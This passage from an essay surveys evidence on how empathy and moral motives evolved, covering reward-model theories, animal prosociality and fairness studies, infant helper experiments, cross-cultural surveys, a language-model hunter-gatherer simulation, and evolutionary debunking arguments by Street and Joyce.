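Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that evolution didn't need to build a special circuit for empathy. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new one will be from how closely it resembles familiar ones. It also saves space by using many of the same concepts for itself and for others. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" therefore produce similar patterns in the brain, and a brain that has learned to dislike the first will tend to dislike the second. Millidge thinks evolution has often had to reduce this natural empathy, for example towards rivals.

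His theory predicts that we feel most for those who resemble us, because their experiences produce patterns most like our own. He points out that people do empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that brains are good at learning that similar things have different consequences. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both goes on liking feta because they like tofu. Likewise, when you watch a friend eat tofu, you taste nothing and stay hungry, so you should soon stop expecting pleasure from it. Suppose, for illustration, that you at first expect a reward of 1 from watching someone eat, and that the expectation falls by a tenth each time no reward comes. After 20 meals the expected reward is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and after 50 it is below 0.01. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes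 hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't think the mistake would last.

This is a strong objection, because concern for other people clearly does last. When Byrnes raised it in the comments on Millidge's essay, Millidge answered that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He also suggested that the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a real reward. That is close to Byrnes's theory. Both now think that shared concepts give the brain a glimpse of what others feel. They still disagree, mostly about how much evolution had to add to make us care.

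### Care for offspring, and approval learned in childhood

The philosopher Patricia Churchland, in *Braintrust* (2011), starts with how animals look after themselves. Every animal with a brain has circuits that make it uncomfortable when it is cold, hungry or in danger. Young mammals are helpless, and Churchland thinks selection modified these circuits so that a mother became uncomfortable when her young were cold, hungry or out of reach. The hormones oxytocin and vasopressin were part of this change. In some species, further small changes extended the same care to mates, relatives and friends. On her account, moral norms came from creatures who already cared about one another and had to learn how to live together.

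Churchland's account explains why concern is strongest for the young, which Millidge's doesn't. It also fits Batson's finding that women felt more concern for a child or a puppy than for a fellow student. But it explains less about how a brain that responds to a crying baby could respond to a phone call about one. Byrnes's predictors would explain that, and his "friend" signal could have come from the circuits for parental care, so Churchland and Byrnes may well both be right.

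People might also learn to value approval without any drive for it. Haggeo Cadenas, in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, points out that a parent's moods matter a great deal to a small child. A happy parent brings food, warmth and kind gestures, while an angry one may shout. The child learns these connections with the same general abilities that teach it that chocolate is good and fire is bad, and it comes to value its parents' approval for its own sake. Approval then makes it safer and faster to learn everything else. A scolding hurts a child's feelings, but it can teach the child to avoid a poisonous mushroom without the risk of dying from it. A farmer's technique may take a year to fail, but an experienced neighbour can frown at it straight away.

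Byrnes's account of desire suggests that if children care about approval only because it has come with food and warmth, they should gradually stop caring as adults who can feed themselves. Cadenas could reply that approval stays useful, because people with a bad reputation lose partners and help. But people can care intensely about what a dead parent would have thought, though no food or warmth depends on it. This makes it more likely that evolution added something beyond this learned association, though a habit learned very early might also be hard to lose. Cadenas's main point, that approval and disapproval pass norms on, holds either way.

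### Consolation in voles and mice

Prairie voles are small American rodents that form lasting pairs. Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, separated voles that lived together, gave one of them mild electric shocks where the other couldn't see, and then reunited them. The unshocked vole groomed its companion much more than usual. It also became anxious, and its stress hormone level rose to match its companion's. Voles did not give strangers this extra grooming. It also stopped when the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that is also active in people who see someone in pain.

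The result fits Churchland's theory well, but other experiments make oxytocin look less essential. According to the review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still form pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced consoling in a related species by silencing neurons that release serotonin into the same part of the cortex (*Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*).

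In mice, vasopressin seems to matter more than oxytocin. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected mice with the painful part of bee venom at the back of the neck, where a mouse can't groom itself. Their cagemates spent about 15 minutes tending them. Grooming made up 72 per cent of this care, and licking the sore spot made up the rest. The cagemates did less if the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, so they were responding to the pain. Mice that couldn't make oxytocin cared for their cagemates normally, but mice without a particular vasopressin receptor gave less care.

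The researchers traced a chain of neurons from the hypothalamus to the amygdala and on to a midbrain area involved in reward. When they switched on the amygdala neurons with light, mice began to groom even healthy cagemates, though they licked the neck only if the other mouse was in pain. In the commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, Fadok (2026) notes that most of these experiments used males and warns against equating grooming in mice with human empathy.

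This is roughly the sort of circuit Byrnes expects, in which another animal's distress reaches the steering part and helping brings a reward. But a mouse may be responding only to a smell or a squeak. None of these experiments tests the boldest part of his theory, that a learned thought about somebody who isn't there can set off the same circuit.

### Why rats free a trapped companion

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow plastic tube that only the free rat could open. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 rats whose tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the rats opened both tubes and usually left some chocolate for their companion.

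Critics think the free rat just wants company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats didn't learn to free a companion if, from the start, the companion could escape only into a separate compartment that the free rat couldn't reach. Other experiments suggest that the tube itself is part of the attraction. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* describes rats that usually freed their companions but went on opening the box once it was empty. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes in each of four sessions, and the hamsters still chose to go back in afterwards. If rats feel the same way about the tube, the trapped rat may not need rescuing.

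But interest in the tube can't be the whole explanation. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) found that rats already taught to open the door did so faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. A desire for company would explain that too. But rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing companions while still opening a tube for chocolate, which fits less well with a desire for company and suggests that rats normally help because they are upset.

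Rats learn which rats to help, whatever their motive for helping. In 2014 Bartal's group reported that white rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats freed black-hooded strangers but not white ones. Their genes evidently prepared them to help whatever kind of rat they grew up with, rather than rats that looked like themselves. This is how we would expect genes to work in a brain that learns its concepts after birth.

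### What psychopathy suggests

Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, but they usually know the rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to pick out the acts that would be wrong even if no law or custom forbade them. The more psychopathic prisoners did about as well as the others. So it seems a person can know what is right but have little motive to do it, as we would expect if the motive depends on rewards that knowledge doesn't supply.

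Byrnes and Millidge explain the missing motive differently. Byrnes suspects that psychopaths have unusually weak bodily arousal, which in his theory would weaken both sympathy and approval but not hunger. Millidge thinks that they are poor at linking situations with rewards of any kind, and notes that they often take reckless risks and learn badly from punishment. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others and measured how much their skin sweated, a sign of arousal. The psychopaths responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. This counts against both explanations, which would lead us to expect weaker responses to threats as well, though other studies have found such weaker responses.

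In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of one hand caressing or hurting another. The offenders' brains responded less, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. The psychopaths seemed able to share other people's feelings when prompted, but not otherwise. This supports Byrnes's view that involuntary attention matters a lot. It also suggests that the overlap between "my pain" and "her pain" isn't enough to make someone care.

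Extremely generous people seem to differ from the average in the opposite direction from psychopaths, in whom the right amygdala tends to be smaller and to respond less to frightened faces. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied 19 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger. On average, the donors' right amygdala was larger than that of 20 other people and responded more strongly to frightened faces. The groups were small, and a brain scan can't show whether the difference made the donors generous. But the pattern is what we would expect if everyone has roughly the same machinery for concern, and it responds more strongly in some people than in others.

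## Whether other evolved minds would share our values

If concern for others can vary in strength between people, evolution could presumably have made it stronger or weaker in a whole species, whose members would then think their own level was normal. Nobody has met another species as intelligent as ours, so researchers who want to know how likely our values were have to study animals, distant human societies, babies and simulated populations. The four views of how moral motives arose lead us to expect roughly the following.

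| View | Other animals | Other cultures | Babies | Simulated populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent social animals develop a moral sense | Concern for companions, and more of it in cleverer species | The same basic virtues | Social feelings early, conscience later | Helpers spread if they can remember or choose partners |
| Our values seem a coincidence only from within | Drives that suit each way of life, with no trend towards ours | Wide agreement, since human brains are alike | Some human preferences from birth | Results that depend on the drives the designer put in |
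| Culture and reasoning built morality on feelings | Sympathy and anger, but no norms | Shared feelings, but different rules about who counts | No moral judgements until others teach them | Almost any norm lasts if enough people enforce it |
| Nature alone cannot account for morality | Kindness, but no sense of duty | A shared core of moral knowledge, often misapplied | Nothing definite | Cooperation, but no grasp of duty |

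Some agreement between cultures is consistent with every view, so it can't do much to separate them, and evidence from animals is more informative. Finding a sense of fairness in several clever social species would strongly support Darwin's view. If none had one, defenders of his view would have to rely almost entirely on human intelligence as the explanation.

### Helping and sharing among apes

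Chimpanzees will hand a person an object that the person is reaching for, and they will open a door so that another chimpanzee can get through. But they rarely give each other food, even when they would lose nothing by it. Some researchers think chimpanzees are helpful until food makes them competitive. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (Tennie, Jensen and Call, 2016) tested another explanation, that chimpanzees appear to help simply because they like handling the apparatus.

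In one experiment, 13 chimpanzees from a group that had seemed helpful in earlier experiments could each release a wooden peg connected to a food box in the next room, where another chimpanzee was trying to get the food out. For six of them, releasing the peg unlocked the box, and for the other seven, it locked the box. Helpful animals should have released the peg only if it unlocked the box. But at first the two groups released it 83 and 86 per cent of the time, and then both lost interest.

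The chimpanzees might not have understood what the peg did, so the researchers let each one go round to the box and learn how to feed itself. When the food was then for themselves, chimpanzees in the unlocking group released the peg 96 per cent of the time, and those in the locking group never did. With a partner at the box again, both groups mostly left the peg alone, even though they knew how to help or hinder.

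This is a small study of captive animals, but it casts doubt on the earlier ones, since an ape that is only playing with a peg will appear generous if moving the peg happens to feed another ape. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* (2014) describes a similar problem. The animals slightly preferred the option that also fed a partner, but the preference disappeared when both options contained the same amount of food, so they had probably been drawn to the larger amount. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* (2018), however, reports some generosity. Tennie and colleagues also suggest that in some experiments chimpanzees were only responding to begging, which seems too dismissive, because people often give for the same reason.

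The comparison with children may also be unfair, because a chimpanzee's partner can't say that it wants the food. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), 18-month-olds in one well-known sharing test chose at random, and two-year-olds chose generously only when the adult said she wanted the food.

Chimpanzees return favours. In an experiment described in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, one chimpanzee could take a certain reward or let a second chimpanzee decide what both would get. If the first seemed to have given up the certain reward, the second was more likely to feed her. But in follow-up studies, chimpanzees did not give food to animals they had watched being generous to somebody else. This result matters for theories of reputation and partner choice, which depend on individuals caring how a possible partner has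 treated others.

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and have a reputation for being gentler. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013), a bonobo alone with a pile of food could open a door to let in either a groupmate or a stranger. Bonobos did share with strangers, but they may have wanted the company. In a later experiment, *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups* (2017), helping took more effort. To drop a piece of apple to a stranger, a bonobo had to leave a toy, climb two metres, hang by one arm and pull out a pin. Bonobos did this even though they got none of the apple. Yet Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave a group of 13 bonobos two different ways to feed one another and found no generosity in either. So bonobos can be kind to strangers, but nobody yet knows why they are generous in some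 experiments and not in others.

### Fairness in monkeys, and the monkeys that share

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchin monkeys swap tokens for food. A monkey who got cucumber while her neighbour got a grape often refused to trade, or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. It looked like a protest against unfairness.

But the monkey may just have seen a grape and been disappointed to get cucumber. To test this, researchers compare how she behaves when a neighbour eats the grape with how she behaves when they only show her one or put it in an empty cage. The results have been mixed. Brosnan's team found an aversion to unequal rewards in a study of 20 chimpanzees but not in a later study of 24. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) pooled the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 18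 species. They found no sign that animals refused food because a partner was getting something better, even when they looked at capuchins and chimpanzees separately. People do react to what a partner gets in equivalent experiments.

The analysis covers only tests in which an animal accepts or refuses what it is offered, and it lacks data from seven eligible papers. Still, it is much better evidence than the study of five female capuchins that started the argument. Its result would not surprise Tomasello, since he thinks fairness began among foragers who needed a partner to get food, and capuchins and chimpanzees mostly find food on their own.

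The best evidence of generosity in monkeys comes from marmosets, small South American monkeys whose groups raise young together. In the test used in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (2020), a marmoset pulls a board towards the cage and holds it there while others take food that it cannot reach itself. Capuchins, which are generally thought cleverer, have been much less consistent, and *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior* (2014) reports that they showed no generosity in a touch-screen test. Tennie and colleagues warn that other researchers have not always repeated the results from monkeys that share childcare. If the results hold, generosity depends more on how a species raises its young than on how clever it is, which fits Churchland's and Batson's idea that concern for others grew out of parental care.

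### Cooperation without kindness

Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat nearly all of them. Relatedness explains why. A worker shares a given gene with a son of the queen with probability ¼. If the queen has mated equally with *n* males, the average probability for a son of another worker is

⅛ + 1/(4*n*)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is ⅜, compared with ¼ to her brothers, so she should prefer her sisters' sons. With two mates, both figures are ¼ and she should have no preference. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, which lowers a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons to 0.15 or less. She then passes on more copies of her genes if she eats her sister's egg and feeds the queen's. Honeybees cooperate about as closely as any society on Earth, and this explanation doesn't require them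 to care about anyone.

Wolves probably have something like affection. They hunt together and bring food to pups that are not their own. But in Yellowstone, attacks by other wolves, mostly from rival packs, are the leading natural cause of death among adults. Male lions form coalitions, often of brothers, and defend a pride together for years. When they take over the pride, they kill the small cubs, and the mothers then become fertile again sooner. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard reported in 2014 that males kill infants in nearly half of the 260 mammal species they examined. Even among marmosets, a dominant female will sometimes kill a subordinate's baby.

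Darwin could answer that none of these animals can reflect on what it has done, but reflection wouldn't help the cubs. Darwin thought remorse required a lasting attachment, and the lion was never attached to the cubs. If he had a human memory, he might feel remorse about deserting his brother in a fight. Darwin's theory predicts that such a lion would have this kind of conscience, but most people would not say he shared our values.

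### What human societies agree about

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested their theory of morality as cooperation on what ethnographers had written about 60 societies around the world. They looked for passages in which people judged any of the seven kinds of conduct on their list, such as helping family, returning favours and respecting property. They found 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them people approved. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. (That is arguably bravery, which is also on the list.)

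Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey in 2024. They made a dictionary of words connected with the seven kinds of conduct and used a computer to count those words in ethnographers' accounts of morality from another 196 societies, bringing the total to 256. Most of the seven appeared in most societies, in every part of the world. Counting words is a crude method, because a passage can mention bravery without praising it, but the counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier readings by people.

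This is strong evidence against the idea that human moralities can differ without limit. It is weaker evidence for the whole theory, because the researchers searched for cooperative conduct and would have learned little about rules unrelated to cooperation. Also, "help your group" counts as the same virtue no matter whom a society includes in the group. The Tlingit, who fished and foraged on the north-west coast of North America, valued generosity and courage but also kept slaves, whom they sometimes killed at ceremonies. The Mundurucú of Brazil, who once raided other peoples to take heads, had a word for everyone who wasn't Mundurucú and spoke of them much as they spoke of the animals they hunted.

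Infanticide is a more complicated case. In 1984, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched the records of a standard sample of 60 societies and found infanticide mentioned in 39. The usual reasons were that the baby was deformed or very ill, that the mother's husband was not the father, or that the mother could not cope, for example with twins or without a husband. Some of these parents may have valued children as much as anyone does but had no good way to keep the baby alive. Their circumstances explain much of the difference between them and us, but circumstances explain much less about a slave-owner who could have paid his workers, or someone who killed a healthy baby because of who its father was.

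Marc Hauser's *Moral Minds* (2006) offers one way to reconcile the agreement with the variation. As Browne explains in *A Science of Morality?*, Hauser thinks children are born with abstract principles for analysing actions, much as they are born ready to learn a grammar. People everywhere would distinguish intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen, for example, while their local culture would determine whom it is wrong to harm. Moralities could therefore vary only within limits. But Hauser's limits are loose enough to allow both the Tlingit and the Quakers, so the theory gives very little idea of how another species would treat outsiders.

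The 256 societies also have too much in common to count as separate tests. Their members are all human, with similar brains and long childhoods, and they often learn from their neighbours. The surveys are therefore evidence about what one species tends to approve of when it lives in groups.

### Babies who watch a climber

If people are born with some moral preferences, these should appear before anyone can have taught them. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a shape with eyes that kept trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered them both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers took this as support for the view that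 judging others by how they behave is a biological adaptation.

Critics pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and that babies may just like bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments in which babies' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the preference. In a related study, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate that result and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only half of their 32 babies chose the helper.

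Then 37 laboratories ran the hill test in a collaboration called ManyBabies. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the result in 2025. The usable data came from 567 babies, and those who saw helping and hindering chose the helper 49 per cent of the time. Hamlin co-wrote a review of the whole project, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). It grants that the result did not support the hypothesis, but says it is hard to tell whether the preference doesn't exist, the method was poor at detecting it, or something else interfered, such as the pandemic.

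Some newer results are positive. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), five-day-old babies saw a helping scene and a hindering scene side by side, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping scene. When the pushed ball was inert, so nobody was being helped, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the scene that matched the helping one. A second group of 18 gave the same result for helping, but the lead researcher changed universities before she could repeat the inert-ball control.

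The newborn finding is striking, since five days is very little time to learn what helping looks like. But 18 babies is a small group, and a baby may look longer at something because it is puzzling or easy to follow. There is now fairly good evidence that babies can tell helping from hindering, but the evidence that they like helpers is much weaker than it seemed in 2007. Even a baby who likes helpers may not be judging anyone's character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests that babies treat help as a sign of who cares about whom.

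Apes show that a mind can tell helpers from hinderers without preferring the helpers. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (Hirel, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which bonobos watched films of a character being helped or hindered in climbing a hill. The bonobos preferred the hinderer, and did so again when human actors did the helping and hindering. The researchers who ran that study suspected that the hinderer looked dominant, and a dominant friend is useful to a bonobo. The bonobos, who along with chimpanzees are our closest relatives, seem to have noticed who was being unkind and preferred him for it. Hirel and colleagues then showed the same films to 12 macaques, who chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, but they watched the screen only about 40 per cent of the time, so this result may mean little.

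### Simulated hunter-gatherers

With a simulation, researchers can at least run history more than once. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are We Moral?*, built a small prehistoric world in which language models played the people. Every run started with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who shared their concern for others, kin-focused agents helped only family, and selfish agents helped nobody. The agents gathered plants, hunted, talked, shared food, robbed, fought and had offspring, which inherited their parent's type exactly. This is how many runs each type survived to the 80th step:

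| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, the kin-focused agents did best, partly by accepting help from universal agents and spending the surplus on their own children. When agents couldn't see one another's types, reciprocal agents sometimes turned away good partners they mistook for selfish ones. Universal agents never had to make that judgement, and nobody misread them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that the best kind of cooperation depends on how hard it is to judge others.

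The idea about judgement is interesting, and payoff tables with fixed strategies would have trouble producing it. But most of the differences are only a run or two. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents lead when judging others is demanding, but they count the setting with less time to talk as an example, and reciprocal agents did better there. The selfish type was also at a disadvantage from the start, because selfish agents had children but never fed them, and newborns in the simulation usually need food from a parent. Zhou and colleagues defined them this way to keep them distinct from the kin-focused type, but a selfish person who feeds his own children and cheats everyone else would have been a more serious competitor.

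A deeper problem with using the simulation as evidence about non-human minds is that the models learned from human writing, which is full of selfish people who distrust each other and end badly. In the setting with scarce food, selfish agents sometimes attacked other selfish agents because they expected no help from them. Selfish minds of any kind might do this, or the models might be reproducing how selfish characters behave in stories. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they ran the first setting on three models, but this adds little evidence because all three had presumably learned from much the same sort of writing. They acknowledge that each agent's conduct follows from the type they assigned to it, and that only the changes in the population are a discovery. The simulation may help explain which kinds of people would do well in a small band, but it assumes that minds come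 in those kinds.

### What one history can show

We know of only one species that has asked where its morality came from. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains why a single success can mislead. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets will all look back on a long record of progress, however rare such a record is, because nobody exists on the other planets to see anything else. They may therefore wrongly think that progress was to be expected.

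Bostrom is writing about the rise of intelligent life, without which nobody could ask the question. Whether the argument carries over to morality depends on whether a species needs morality in order to ask. Take the two theories from the earlier example, on which 80 per cent or 5 per cent of intelligent social species come to care about strangers, and again start from even odds. Now suppose that a caring species is *k* times as likely as an uncaring one to develop science and wonder about its origins. Among the species that wonder, the share that care is

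0.8*k* / (0.8*k* + 0.2) on the first theory, and 0.05*k* / (0.05*k* + 0.95) on the other.

| *k* | Probability of the 80 per cent theory, once we learn that humans care |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 54% |
| Only caring species ever wonder | 50% |

In the last row our own kindness tells us nothing, which is Bostrom's case. (The calculation treats us as a random pick from all the species that wonder, and philosophers disagree about whether to reason that way.)

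For trust and cooperation within a group, *k* is probably large. Science needs people who teach one another, share what they find and mostly tell the truth, and it is hard to imagine a species doing it without cooperation. So our having norms and keeping promises is only weak evidence that most intelligent species do. For concern about outsiders, *k* may be close to 1, because people can think about morality without having much of that concern. Aristotle, for example, considered why animals have no sense of justice, and he also defended slavery. Bostrom's argument therefore does little to weaken the inference from human concern for strangers. That inference is weak for a different reason, which is that human beings have cared about strangers in some times and places and enslaved them in others, and it isn't obvious which a theory ought to predict.

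Other animals largely escape the problem, since we would be here to study them whether or not they were kind. Different species don't all provide independent evidence, because a trait we share with chimpanzees may have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. But our line separated from the marmosets' some forty million years ago, and most other monkeys and apes descended from our shared ancestor don't give food to their neighbours unprompted. If the marmoset experiments hold up, a readiness to share food this way probably evolved at least twice, both times in a species whose adults help raise one another's young. Nobody has yet found another species whose members mind unfairness the way people do, whether to themselves or to strangers.

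## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines moral beliefs

If no other species minds unfairness the way people do, unfairness may not really be wrong, and evolution may just have made it seem wrong to us. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that the cause of a belief gives us reason to stop trusting it. In 2006 the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce separately published the two most discussed debunking arguments about morality.

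### What a debunking argument needs

Every belief has a cause, so describing the cause can't by itself count against the belief. You believe there is a kettle on the stove because light from the kettle reached your eyes, and that is a good reason to trust the belief. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example of Joyce's in which the cause does matter. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and you then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. This doesn't show that you are wrong, and one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. But the pill would have worked even if no baobab had ever grown there, so until you look it up, you have no reason to keep the belief.

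A debunker therefore has to show what caused the belief, and that this cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Even then, the argument fails if the believer has other good grounds, as you would if you had since read a book on Australian trees. In the case of morality, debunkers claim that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs and favoured them for their effect on reproduction, not their truth.

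### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere, for example, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat people well if they have treated us well. We can imagine creatures who believe the opposite, but they would leave few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped simpler tendencies rather than judgements contained in our genes. One such tendency is a chimpanzee's feeling that help from a companion calls for help in return. People later put these feelings into words, and sometimes rejected them on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, we would have quite different views about males who kill another male's young.

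Her argument against moral realism then runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people judge to be good, bad, right and wrong.
2. According to realists, some of these judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels.
3. Either this influence has nothing to do with the independent truths, or it has something to do with them.
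4. If it has nothing to do with them, our judgements could match the truths only by an extraordinary stroke of luck, and most of them are probably false.
5. If it has something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths.
6. But there is a better scientific explanation, which is that these judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce.
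7. So realists have to accept either that most of our moral judgements are probably false or a poor scientific explanation. Neither is acceptable, so we should give up realism.

Street compares the possibility in step 4 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but you would have no reason to expect to.

Step 6 depends on comparing two explanations of moral beliefs, such as people's belief that they should look after their children. A realist can answer that the belief is true, and that knowing this helped our ancestors. Street answers that parents who held the belief looked after their children, and so left more descendants. Her explanation doesn't need any moral truths. It also covers judgements that many of us now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which realists can hardly say our ancestors came to believe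 because it was true.

Realists often appeal to pain, as Nagel does. Street replies that some patients on certain drugs report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist that it was still bad for him. And if it counts as pain only when he minds it, its badness depends partly on his attitude. This is a good reply about a person's own pain, but it doesn't settle whether a stranger has a reason to relieve it, which is the question that matters most for morality.

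### What Street and Joyce conclude

Street concludes that values depend on the creatures who value things, or as she puts it, "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". She doesn't take this to mean that nothing is right or wrong. On the kind of view she favours, people have a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their value judgements against one another and against the facts, so they can be mistaken about their reasons. For example, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that belief wouldn't survive the test. But if it would survive, Street can't say that he has missed a truth that holds for everyone.

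This avoids the dilemma as etiquette does. Nobody worries that history has given us false beliefs about which fork to use, because our customs make one fork the right one. Yudkowsky's account of "right" would also count as antirealist by Street's definition, since it offers no further standard that favours our values over the Pebblesorters'.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs lack justification. He thinks people evolved a conscience because the rewards of cooperation are often distant while the temptation to cheat is immediate, and someone who feels that cheating is forbidden finds it easier to resist. We can explain this without supposing that anything really is forbidden, just as we can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any. In Joyce's view, our moral beliefs might happen to be true, but we have no reason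 to think so. He would still keep moral language, because he thinks it is useful.

Others accept much of Street's reasoning but draw different conclusions. Nagel keeps moral realism and rejects the usual evolutionary account, and some theists argue that only God could have made our moral beliefs match the truth.

### Whether a further fact could explain the match

The philosopher David Enoch defends moral realism by supposing that survival is, on the whole, good. Selection favoured creatures who tried to survive, and so it favoured creatures who thought survival was good. Their belief would then be true, and not by accident, even though the goodness of survival did not cause it. Erik Wielenberg makes a similar argument about rights. He argues that any creature able to believe it has rights has the kind of mind that gives it rights, so those who believe they have rights are correct, whatever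 caused the belief.

Both arguments begin with a moral claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we are entitled to rely on such a claim if evolution is what makes it attractive to us. A philosopher among Darwin's imaginary bees could begin with the claim that the growth of the hive is good, and show in the same way that it is no accident that bees are right about their duty to kill their brothers. Because the same reasoning supports both our moral beliefs and the bees', it can't show which to trust.

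However, Street faces a similar difficulty. She says our judgements would match the truth only by luck, but we can't tell how much luck that would take without some idea of what the truth is. If suffering is bad and children's lives matter, evolution gave us fairly accurate judgements. If we may not assume anything about right and wrong, we can't say those judgements are inaccurate either. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. He takes a moral claim and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false.

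This reply casts doubt on whether evolution gives us a new reason to distrust all our moral beliefs at once, but it adds no support for those beliefs.

### Whether moral truths are truths about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, try to explain how knowing moral truths could have helped our ancestors, which Street thinks realists can't do. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and evolution 2* (2014), they take moral truths to be truths about human cooperation and the practices that support it. A forager who could tell a fair share from an unfair one would know which offers would keep her partners and which would drive them away. Sterelny and Fraser call true moral beliefs a "fuel for success" because people use them to guide their dealings with others. They claim to vindicate realism only partly, because the advantage of having true beliefs is just one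 of many sources of moral thinking.

This is a strong reply to step 6. Street prefers her explanation partly because it doesn't need independent moral truths, but Sterelny and Fraser don't add any mysterious facts. Everyone already agrees that some ways of dividing meat keep partners together and others don't. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) also defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

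The philosopher David Copp had proposed that moral truths depend on which rules would let a society meet its basic needs, such as stable cooperation and peace with its neighbours. Street answered that Copp finds this theory plausible because he has evolved intuitions like everyone else's, so it is no surprise that our evolved beliefs fit it. We have no list of moral truths from another source to compare our beliefs with.

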